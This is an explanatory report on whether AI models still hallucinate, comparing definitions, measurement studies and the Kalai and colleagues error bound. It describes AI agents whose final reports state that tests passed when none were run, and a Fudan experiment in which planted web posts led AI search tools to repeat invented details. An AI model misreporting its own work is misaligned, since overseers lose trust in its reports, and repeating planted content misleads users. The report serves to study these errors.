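# Are AI hallucinations still a problem? Invented content, wrong output and what automated checks miss

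## The dispute over whether AI still hallucinates

An AI hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a system presents as fact, such as a citation to a scientific paper that doesn't exist. People agree on that example but disagree about what else counts. Some use the word only for invented content, meaning a source, quotation, event or thing that the model made up and presented as real. Others use it for any wrong output, including answers that are outdated, badly reasoned or misleadingly incomplete. Two people can therefore look at the same systems and disagree about whether hallucinations are still a problem.

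On 6 February 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." He was responding to investors' fears that Nvidia's customers were overspending on data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) reports that he said the spending was justified and would continue for seven or eight years.

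In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*, the AI news site The Decoder flatly denied Huang's statement. It allowed that he may have meant "significantly less", but argued that the main difficulty would remain even then, because hallucinations follow from the probabilistic way language models work. It also argued that if the problem were gone, AI-written code could go straight into use and medical diagnoses could do without a doctor, and neither has happened. That is a good argument against the claim that models no longer make mistakes, which is how The Decoder took Huang's remark. It is weaker against the claim that they seldom invent things, since a model that never made up a source could still misdiagnose a patient. That models work by probability is a reason to expect some errors, but it doesn't indicate how many.

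Huang did not say which claim he was making, and his other remarks don't settle it. Braun, in *Trustworthy AI that does not lie is still many years away*, reports a conversation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which Huang said he expected hallucination to persist for many years. Eleven days after the CNBC interview, Mishra (2026), in *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location*, reported the CNBC presenter Jim Cramer's account that Huang had put current AI at roughly 90% correct. The figure is third-hand and isn't tied to any task, so it is weak evidence. Still, "no longer hallucinating" and "wrong a tenth of the time" are compatible if the first refers to invention and the second to errors of every kind.

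Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* took a similar position in May 2026. It said that AI tools may be inventing less but still give inaccurate answers in polished, very confident language, and that these errors are harder to notice than obvious fabrications. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that the systems are "plausibility engines", not truth engines, because their makers optimise them for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction. In one of the article's examples, researchers at the Yale School of Medicine found that AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A count of fabrications would miss such omissions, though they could matter to a doctor who relied on the notes.

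In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told reporters that he suspected AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". The full remark, quoted in BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a repost of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, begins with a caveat that later retellings tend to omit: "It really depends how you measure it." TechCrunch used "hallucinate" in the narrow sense of making things up and presenting them as true. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), Amodei made the claim at two events and limited it to well-defined factual settings.

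Even within those limits, a lower error rate would not make AI errors equivalent to human ones. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in a Harvard journal on misinformation, traces AI hallucinations to layers of technical weakness, including gaps in the training data and faults in retrieval, and contrasts these with how people come to spread falsehoods. A colleague who has forgotten a paper's title will usually say so or leave it out, whereas a model may supply a title, three authors and a page range. Readers have long practice with human lapses of this sort and very little with invented references, so Amodei's claim that models hallucinate in "more surprising ways" may matter more than his claim that they do so "less".

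Evidence published in late 2026 supports both sides. On 2 November, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations ChatGPT wrote for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, the newer models rarely fabricated citations, though some still did. A day later, Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, described the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero" and complained that journals were still publishing general conclusions about AI drawn from a 2024 model. Queen and Zou's full results are more mixed. In their tests, invented software package names and hallucinations in specialist fields had weakened but not disappeared.

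On the other side, Exame's *Por que a IA mente?* (2026), published in Brazil on 26 September, called hallucination one of AI's most persistent problems. Suspect citations in scientific papers support that view. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used an automated check on the citations in half a million papers. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the team found suspect citations in about one paper in 1,600 in 2023 and one in 435 in early 2026, though it could not show that AI had produced all of them.

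These results are compatible because Queen and Zou measured what a model writes in response to a prompt, while Topaz's team measured what appeared in print. Topaz, quoted in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, attributed the rise to the probable spread of language models, including older ones, among authors. If enough people start using these models, the number of bad citations can grow even as the rate per answer falls.

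### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Clubic's *Hallucinations de l'IA* gives the usual account of how one is trained. The model reads an enormous quantity of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this billions of times. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, along with the forms in which facts usually appear, such as how a court citation looks or where the year goes in a bibliography.

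A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far, a process that doesn't involve looking anything up. Duke University Libraries, in a January 2026 post for students, give the capital of Peru as an example. So many documents name Lima that a model reproduces the fact reliably. When asked for a paper on an obscure subject, the model has much less training text to draw on. It may then produce a plausible title for a paper that does not exist, and that answer looks as certain as the one about Lima.

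A closed-book answer draws only on the model's training. With retrieval, software first searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The reader can then open those passages and use them as a reference to check the answer. Axios noted that retrieval has made answers more accurate, but not 100% accurate. A model can misstate a passage, and the passage itself can be false.

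Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes how researchers at Fudan University tested the second possibility on the live web. They posted articles from ordinary accounts about an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", then asked ten AI search tools the same questions about it every day for a week. Eight of the ten cited the posts. Once it began citing them, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, linked to the posts in 30 of 32 answers, and ChatGPT did so in 7 of 20. The planted details appeared less often, in 53% of Grok's answers, 10% of ChatGPT's and none of those from Perplexity, another search tool. Tools that repeated the details reported their sources accurately, but their answers were wrong because people had made the details up.

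A model can also abstain, by stating that it does not know or has too little information to answer. Peter Ruppersberg, who developed AI that guides doctors during heart procedures, described to Exame how his current company builds abstention into a system. The software handles a fixed set of decisions and compares each new case with the cases it learned from. When it finds nothing similar, or when confidence is low, it withholds an answer and requests more information or calls in a specialist. People ask general chatbots about anything, however, and Exame observes that these chatbots nearly always give some answer. Abstention also complicates error counts, because a model that declines most of the hard questions will make few errors but give little help.

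Agents act as well as write. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented in September 2026, as a model that works this way and can complete a piece of work from beginning to end, making decisions and using tools. An agent usually finishes with a report on what it did. The model writes that report token by token like any other text, so it may state that every test passed when the agent ran none of them. No document can settle whether such a statement is true, so somebody has to check the computer.

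An agent can also fail without writing a false sentence. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved extremely hard problems but misjudged what the user wanted done. Counting invented sources would miss this failure, even though the user gets the wrong piece of work.

### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a parent asks an AI search tool about medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the answer includes the sentence "Children who take stimulants do better than children who get no treatment." The link after it leads to a well-known trial, which Caulfield summarises in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*. The trial lasted 14 months and randomly assigned children to one of four groups: medication at higher doses under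 close medical supervision, behavioural therapy, both, or ordinary community care.

The first reader opens all four links, finds four real publications by the people named, and concludes that the tool did not hallucinate. The second reader also reads about the trial and concludes that the tool did hallucinate, because the trial had no untreated group and so can't support a statement about children who get no treatment. It compared closely managed medication with looser medication and with therapy. Children in community care were usually taking stimulants too, in smaller and less regular doses.

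Neither reader is wrong about the facts. The first was looking for invented content, and there is none. The second found a claim that its cited source does not support. A paediatrician might add that the claim could still be true, based on other trials, and wonder why the citation matters. Clubic's definition of hallucination would support the second reader, because it covers statements that a model attributes to a source that does not contain them, whether or not they are true.

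The two readers also did different amounts of work. Opening four links takes a minute, but finding out who was in a trial's comparison group takes much longer, and most people who ask a chatbot a question hope to avoid that work.

### Three questions

Much of the public argument fails to separate three questions: what the speaker counts as a hallucination, how often it happens, and how much of it people or automated checks catch before it does harm.

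What counts as a hallucination can change how large the problem appears. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"), an opinion piece from Taiwan (張, 2026), cites an analysis by the firm ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in companies. Problems related to hallucination made up less than 10% of the failures, while breakdowns in carrying out tasks or escalating them made up 31.1%. However, an agent that reports a job as finished when it is not could go under either heading, so the size of each share depends on how such incidents are classified.

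How often AI hallucinates depends on the task and the model, as well as on how hallucination is defined. The same piece gives error rates of 0.7% to 1.9% for the best models on selected tests, and hallucination rates of 58% to 88% for major models on legal queries. Someone who remembers only one of these ranges will still feel well informed. All of these figures are second-hand, and the piece doesn't establish that they measure the same thing.

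The harm a hallucination does depends on what happens after the model writes it. The consultancy Deloitte used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a report for the Australian government, and 張 writes that the text contained made-up court rulings and citations. The original was dated 4 July 2025 and the corrected version 26 September, so the errors stood in a finished report for twelve weeks. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the notice now in the document on his blog. According to the notice, the corrections in no way affect the report's findings or recommendations, a claim about harm that readers would have to check separately.

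Catching an error takes more than noticing that something looks odd. Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate three things that studies of users often merge: doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and using it in a decision. Someone short of time can doubt an answer, skip the check, and act on it anyway.

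## What counts as a hallucination

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in AI the word instead means nonfactual content that a model writes in response to a question, often without any sign that it is made up. Researchers agree on little beyond that, partly because the AI meaning has changed several times since 2019.

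### From mistranslation to almost any error

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2019 study of machine translation by Lee and colleagues. Lee's team made small changes to a sentence and looked for translations unrelated to the original. For example, a program might turn a German sentence about a train timetable, with one word misspelt, into fluent English about a football match. Anyone who reads both languages can spot that error without knowing when the train leaves, because they only need to compare the English with the German.

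Researchers working on automatic summaries soon adopted the word and changed its meaning. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. By 2023, when Ji and colleagues surveyed the field, researchers commonly separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which can't be verified from it. If an article reports that a factory closed in March, giving the month as May in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding that the factory had 400 workers is an extrinsic one, even if the figure is correct.

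A correct figure in a summary can count as a hallucination if the source document doesn't contain it. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document contains, and a reader who has only the document can't tell a true addition from a false one.

People then began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, and judged the answers against the real world. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers stretched "source" to include databases and general knowledge, until many papers used "hallucination" to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. Leon Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* explains the two terms specialists use to distinguish these standards. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied document, factuality is agreement with the real world, and a model can achieve either without the other.

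The term was used even more loosely outside research. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* collects definitions from 2023, including "a model's logical mistakes" (OpenAI) and "making up information" (the technology site The Verge). A model that draws a bad inference from true premises has hallucinated under OpenAI's definition but not under The Verge's.

Recent academic definitions are often broader than either. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the research, counts logical fallacies as hallucinations alongside factual errors and departures from the source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", and applies the word to images, video and audio as well as text. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 types. Some are familiar, such as an invented entity or a made-up quotation from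 a real person, but others include leaving out details of a source, repetition, and missing the tone or length that the user requested, so a correct 300-word answer counts as a hallucination if the user wanted 200 words.

Other researchers have changed the reference instead. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its data. The paper defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data does not support. This definition suits a study of what models learn from their data, but it gives strange results elsewhere. If every text in the training data names a former prime minister as the current one, a model that repeats the name has not hallucinated under this definition.

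### Four things a definition has to fix

Liu and colleagues published their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They argue that all these uses share one structure and that people disagree because they leave parts of it unstated. In their opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

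To settle the case, the test's designer must first choose the reference, which Liu and colleagues call the "reference world model". This is whatever determines the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. For the Holmes question, it could be the passage or the real world. Formally, the reference consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (the instructions, conversation or actions so far) and rules about which combinations can occur. The history matters because the truth can depend on it. In a text-based game, for instance, an agent may be able to see an object only if it picked up a lamp earlier.

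The designer then specifies the view, which is the part of the reference that the model is given when it answers. A closed-book model is given none of it, while a model with retrieval is given the passages that the software found. An answer can be false even when the view is empty. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a closed-book model with no access to prize records names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The answer is false because Jon Fosse won.

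A conflict rule determines which source takes priority when two conflict. The claim that Holmes has no real address is false if the passage overrides general knowledge, and true if the real world overrides the passage. The Holmes dispute is about this rule, so more facts about the model would not resolve it.

Finally, a truth function T takes the input and a claim from the output, and returns true, false or unknown. Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in that output. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y), even if all the others are true.

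Liu and colleagues work through several cases this way. In one, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A model's summary gives the correct revenue but says that the company beat expectations and that its chief executive praised a strong performance. Judged against the article, the revenue claim is true and the other two are false. In another case, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved document says that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital. The model names a capital anyway, which is false, and adds that two million people live there, which is classed as unknown.

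The "unknown" verdict undermines the claim that this definition covers all the earlier ones. Maynez and colleagues would count a true addition to a summary as a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an addition that the document neither supports nor contradicts is unknown, so it doesn't count. A designer could remove this difference by treating everything absent from the document as false, and Liu and colleagues come close to this when they describe the earnings article as "complete and authoritative". But then a correct statement about where the company is headquartered would count as false if the article omitted it.

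They also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for false beliefs about the reference. In one of their examples, an agent has to find and click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click "Submit", which is a hallucination because that button does not exist. An agent that reads the form correctly but chooses a poor course of action has made a planning error. In an incentive error, a model may register that it is uncertain but answer confidently anyway, because its training or instructions encouraged it to.

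This distinction is useful, but Liu and colleagues' formal definition can't capture it. Suppose two models both name Murakami as the 2023 winner. One has learned the wrong name, while the other has learned nothing reliable and is guessing because its training rewarded guesses. Both outputs make the same false claim, so the truth function classifies both as hallucinations, even though Liu and colleagues count such a guess as an incentive error. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would need evidence from inside the model or from its answers to other prompts.

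Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a failure to abstain. Liu and colleagues reply that abstaining can prevent a false statement without completing the task. An agent that overlooks the button it needs may accurately report that it couldn't find a way to pay a bill, but the bill is still unpaid. That is a reason to measure completed tasks as well as false claims, but it does little to rebut the case for abstaining, because a customer who learns that a payment failed can try again, while one who receives a false confirmation won't know to.

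A common definition is useful even though each field already has its own tests and repairs. A model can become more faithful to documents while becoming less accurate about the world, because faithfulness is checked against the documents and accuracy against facts about the world. A buyer who reads that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%" can't tell which of these has improved unless the seller says what the output was checked against.

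The reference for judging a claim is easy to name in chess, where a program can check "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board and the rules. For most questions that people ask a chatbot, no complete reference exists. Liu and colleagues accept this and suggest a limited substitute, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date or a set of clinical guidelines. Such a test measures agreement with the chosen source, so it can count a correct answer as wrong when the model is more up to date than the source.

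### Confident errors only

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination. An answer is confident unless it openly expresses doubt. If a bridge opened in 1972, "It opened in 1974" is a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, maybe 1974" is not. Many other definitions require the error to be plausible. Kim and colleagues object that current models are fluent by default, so nearly everything they write is plausible in that sense. Confidence matters more to a reader, because a wrong answer that sounds certain gives no cue to check it.

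Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences held between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted output that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicted itself. The 35% probably overstates support for the strict definition, because it includes papers that require only plausibility, a standard Kim and colleagues reject.

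They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. The sample is small, and researchers who answer a survey about definitions may care about them more than most. But the respondents answered before seeing Kim and colleagues' proposal, so it can't have influenced their replies. Since so few made the distinction in their own work, published hallucination rates may include answers in which the model admitted that it didn't know.

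Kim and colleagues then sort confident wrong answers into two kinds by rewording the question. An error is persistent if no rewording corrects it and recoverable if at least one does. For example, if a model's training data ends before an election, no rewording will reliably make it name the winner. Recoverable errors resemble a well-known slip that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

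In the full test, each question gets 30 paraphrases without hints, several versions of the instructions and five settings for how the model picks its words. One of those settings is the temperature, which controls how far the model may stray from the most likely next word, as Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains. If any version produces the right answer, the error is recoverable. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the error is persistent.

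These labels depend on how many paraphrases the tester tries. One more paraphrase might produce the right answer and change an error's label from persistent to recoverable, but not the reverse. The measured share of persistent errors is therefore an upper limit. In practice, the labels were stable after about ten paraphrases.

The term "recoverable" also sounds more reassuring than it should. For the typical recoverable question, one of the two models tested answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and the other 13%. A user who rephrases such a question once will probably get another wrong answer, and may have no way to recognise a right one.

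The instructions made a large difference as well. When the prompts demanded only an answer, 36% of the questions the models got wrong were persistent errors, 62% were recoverable and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues instead invited the models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while the recoverable share hardly changed. Both models were small (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) and the questions were short factual ones, so the proportions may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026. But they show that someone who uses the strict definition can report far fewer hallucinations without the model getting more questions right.

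The labels also don't match the definition, because they apply to questions rather than individual answers. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the model wrongly answers "1974" without hedging. If the model never gives the right year but replies "I don't know" to one of the paraphrases of the question, Kim and colleagues label the question as uncertainty. Yet the user never saw that paraphrase and received a confident error of the kind their definition describes. The labels are therefore better suited to diagnosing a model than to counting how often its users encounter such errors.

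### Fabrication, bullshit and confabulation

Many writers would rather drop the word "hallucination." Stephens (2025), in *AI's Habit of Information Fabrication ("Hallucination")*, argues that "fabrication" is the accurate term for what models do when they make something up instead of answering "I don't know." About 40% of researchers in a study that Kim and colleagues cite also preferred it. "Fabrication" fits an invented court case well, but not an outdated fact or an arithmetic slip, and in everyday English it suggests an intention to deceive.

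In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater propose calling these errors bullshit rather than hallucinations. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is distinct from lying. As Nordot summarises the distinction, a liar knows the truth and chooses to say something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves a purpose. Hicks and his colleagues argue that a language model is at least a "soft bullshitter", because its makers designed it to produce text that resembles human writing, not text that is true. They object to "hallucination" because it implies that the model was trying to perceive something and failed.

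The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar objection. She argues that perceiving is something minds do, and that a language model doesn't perceive anything. She and her collaborators prefer the term "undesirable output", and stress that the system produces true and false sentences in the same way. Furze, who reports her view, thinks the choice of word affects which remedy people look for. People who believe the model is hallucinating may expect better sources to fix the problem, while those who think of it as bullshitting will expect to keep checking its answers.

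This may be good advice, but "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" in a measurement. If the word describes how a model produces text, it applies to correct answers too, and the rate is always 100%. Even someone who fully accepts Hicks and his colleagues' account of the process needs another word for the wrong answers. Furze himself uses "hallucination" for the rest of his article because, he says, people search for that term.

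Tshilidzi Marwala makes a different complaint in *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (United Nations University, 2025), arguing that the metaphor excuses developers by making a predictable engineering failure look like a human quirk. He suggests "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" or "factual inconsistency" instead. He has a fair point about public relations, though a company could use "factual inconsistency" to avoid responsibility just as easily. "Confabulation" also comes from human psychology, which is his objection to "hallucination". Doctors use it for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Marwala also writes that these systems have no built-in way to say "I don't know". Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong, since inviting small models to give that answer was enough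 to get it on many of the questions that they got wrong.

Another problem with "confabulation" is that researchers have given it two technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 for arbitrary wrong answers that change when the model answers the same question again. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong however the tester asks, which this report calls persistent errors.

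Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for the birth year of a minor painter born in 1871. If the model answers 1869 every time, Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not, because the answer never changes. If the answers vary and include 1871 once or twice, Farquhar and colleagues would call the wrong ones confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues would call the error recoverable. Both groups would use the word "confabulation" if the model gave several different years, all of them wrong. Readers therefore need to check which paper's definition a "confabulation rate" uses.

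### Nine cases under four definitions

The table below applies four definitions to nine answers. "Invented" is the narrow sense, made-up content presented as real. "Unsupported" means that a source the model cited or was given does not back the claim, whether or not the claim is true. For the agent, that source is the record of the commands it ran. "False" means wrong about the world, or about the state of a computer, at the time of the answer. "Confidently false" means false and stated without expressing doubt.

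| Case | Invented | Unsupported by the source | False | Confidently false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citation to a paper that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A citation to a real paper that does not contain the claim | No | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| A true fact added to a summary | No | Yes | No | No |
| A former office-holder named as the current one, closed-book | No | No source | Yes | Yes |
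| A wrong total for the figures in a supplied table | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faithful repeat of a false web page | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, maybe 1974", when the year was 1972, closed-book | No | No source | Yes | No |
| A summary of a medicine leaflet that omits a warning | No | No | No | No |
| An agent's report that tests passed when it ran none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the nonexistent paper and the agent's report count under all four definitions. This set contains two hallucinations if you count invented content and at least six if you count false claims. The "unsupported" and "confidently false" columns each contain five definite cases but share only three. Two evaluators could therefore report the same rate for one model while counting different errors.

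An answer that cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't contain is hard to classify because it makes two claims. The first is about the world and may be true, but theDAG second, that the paper supports the first, is false. If the first claim is true, an evaluator who checks only that claim will pass the answer, while one who opens the paper will fail it. Xu and colleagues might move this case into the first column, since they treat an invented statement about a real entity as a form of fabrication.

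Whether naming the outdated office-holder counts as a hallucination depends on what the claim is checked against. The claim is false in the real world, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* does not count it as a hallucination if the training data contained the old name. Kim and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, listing missing recent information among the causes of persistent errors, which they regard as the hardest kind of hallucination to correct.

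The false web page shows that an AI's output can be faithful to its source and still be untrue. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI search summaries presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, lists a similar error under hallucinations, in which Google's Gemini repeated advice from the discussion site Reddit to add glue to cheese so that it sticks to pizza. As with the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", people made up the content and the AI repeated it, so an evaluator who checks only faithfulness to the source would find no error.

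The hedged date shows how much the choice of definition can favour a cautious model. The table marks the answer as false because the year is wrong, but Kim and colleagues would class it as uncertainty. Liu and colleagues would also leave it out, because "maybe" is too vague to test. They would include "There is a 70% chance that it was 1974", since a tester can compare stated probabilities with how often the answers turn out right.

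None of the four definitions covers the omitted warning, because every sentence in the summary is true and comes from the leaflet. Yet this omission could be the most dangerous case in the table. Xu and colleagues do count omissions as hallucinations when the task calls for complete information. To detect an omission, an evaluator has to know what the answer should have included, which is much harder than checking the sentences it contains.

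### The case for the narrow use

The best argument for using "hallucination" only for invented content is that it identifies a cause and a remedy. When a model cites a paper that doesn't exist, it has generated a plausible title because it had no real one to give, rather than misreading a source or relying on an old edition. A developer can respond by connecting the model to a library catalogue or by making it easier for the model to abstain. Neither helps with a wrong total, for which the model needs a calculator. Calling both errors hallucinations makes it harder to see which fix is working.

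Invented sources are also easy to count consistently. Two people who search for the same title will usually agree on whether it exists, but they may disagree about whether a summary is misleadingly incomplete. Partly because of that consistency, Queen and Zou could repeat a 2023 measurement of fake citations on newer models and make a meaningful comparison.

The argument about measurement is stronger than the one about causes. An invented citation often fills a gap in what the model has learned. The agent that reports tests it never ran has no such gap, because it can read the record of its commands, which contains no tests. The right check is to read that record, since connecting the agent to a library catalogue wouldn't help. Both errors are inventions, but they have different causes and remedies. Naming an outdated office-holder is not an invention, but it has the same cause as many fake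 citations, missing knowledge, and retrieval can help with both. Kim and colleagues' division is a better guide to the remedy, since the methods they tested corrected far more recoverable errors than persistent ones.

Using "hallucination" narrowly also makes it easy to mislead people with a true statement. Furze writes that at least one seller of AI research tools for lawyers advertised "hallucination-free" citations. That could have been accurate if it meant only that every cited case exists. Stanford researchers, who also counted wrong answers and citations that didn't support the statements attached to them, found hallucinations in the tools they tested. A lawyer might reasonably have thought the advertisement covered those errors too.

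### The case for the broad use

The best argument for using the term broadly is that a wrong answer can do the same harm whatever caused it. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites the case of an Air Canada customer whom the airline's chatbot misled about bereavement fares, which led to a legal dispute. The customer's loss would have been the same whether the chatbot had invented a policy, misread the real one or repeated an outdated page. Definitions that count only the first as a hallucination also let companies report progress while their customers keep getting wrong answers.

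That is a good reason to count all the errors that cause harm, but it isn't a reason to give them all the same name. The customer may not care what caused an error, but the airline needs to know in order to prevent the next one. It has to change the chatbot if the chatbot invented a policy, and update the website if the chatbot repeated an outdated page. A single figure for wrong output would show that the airline had a problem, but not which fix it needed.

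How confidently an error is stated also matters to the person harmed, because it affects the damage even when the error is the same. If the answer had included "I'm not certain, please check the fare rules", the customer could have found the right page before he paid. The broad use of "hallucination" doesn't account for confidence. This is the strongest point in favour of Kim and colleagues' definition, although a hedge protects only people who have the time and means to check.

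The broad use of the term also groups together errors that differ greatly in seriousness. Xu and colleagues list an answer in the wrong tone alongside an invented fact, and a summary that repeats itself alongside one that omits a detail. A long list is useful for their purpose, which is to train software to recognise many kinds of fault. But a total based on such a list could mislead as a measure of risk. It could fall because a model had stopped repeating itself, even if the model left out medical warnings as often as before. A hospital choosing a system to summarise patients' records would need a separate count of missing warnings.

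## Why models invent answers and what reduces it

A language model trained only on true sentences would still be likely to state some falsehoods, according to a mathematical argument by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In a revised version, published in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. This definition covers more than invented content but excludes answers that admit doubt.

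Some researchers trace invented answers to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which pushes it toward errors about facts it had no way to learn. Developers later correct many of these errors, but they compare models using tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

### Writing valid text and recognising it

The argument is that writing a valid sentence is at least as hard as judging whether one is valid, because anyone can turn a program that writes sentences into one that judges them by checking how much probability it assigns to a given sentence. If the training data gives no basis for telling true birthdays from false ones, a model that closely matches that data can't reliably write true birthdays.

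To make this precise, let E be the set of plausible false texts and V the set of valid ones, which includes "I don't know". Half the examples in the judging test come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Kalai and his colleagues prove that

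err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones, and is small for most factual questions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in the training data. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down.

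Suppose a woman's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. This is wrong for the true dates, which make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

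The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. A false text above the cut-off accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, which is at least twice as much. Below the cut-off, the misjudged texts are valid ones to which the model gives too low a probability. A calibrated model writes text below the cut-off about as often as such text occurs in the data. Each valid text there has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the text below the cut-off must be false.

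### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell from enough examples because spelling follows rules, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares predicting such facts to labelling photographs of pets with each animal's date of birth, which would produce errors however advanced the algorithm.

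Kalai and his colleagues estimate how many facts, such as people's birthdays, are missing from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If an ecologist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how often the model will be asked about a fact that isn't there. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors fall on facts missing from the training data, so the model would make them even if it had memorised every fact that appears once.

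In full, with sr as the share of facts seen once and N as the number of training examples, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

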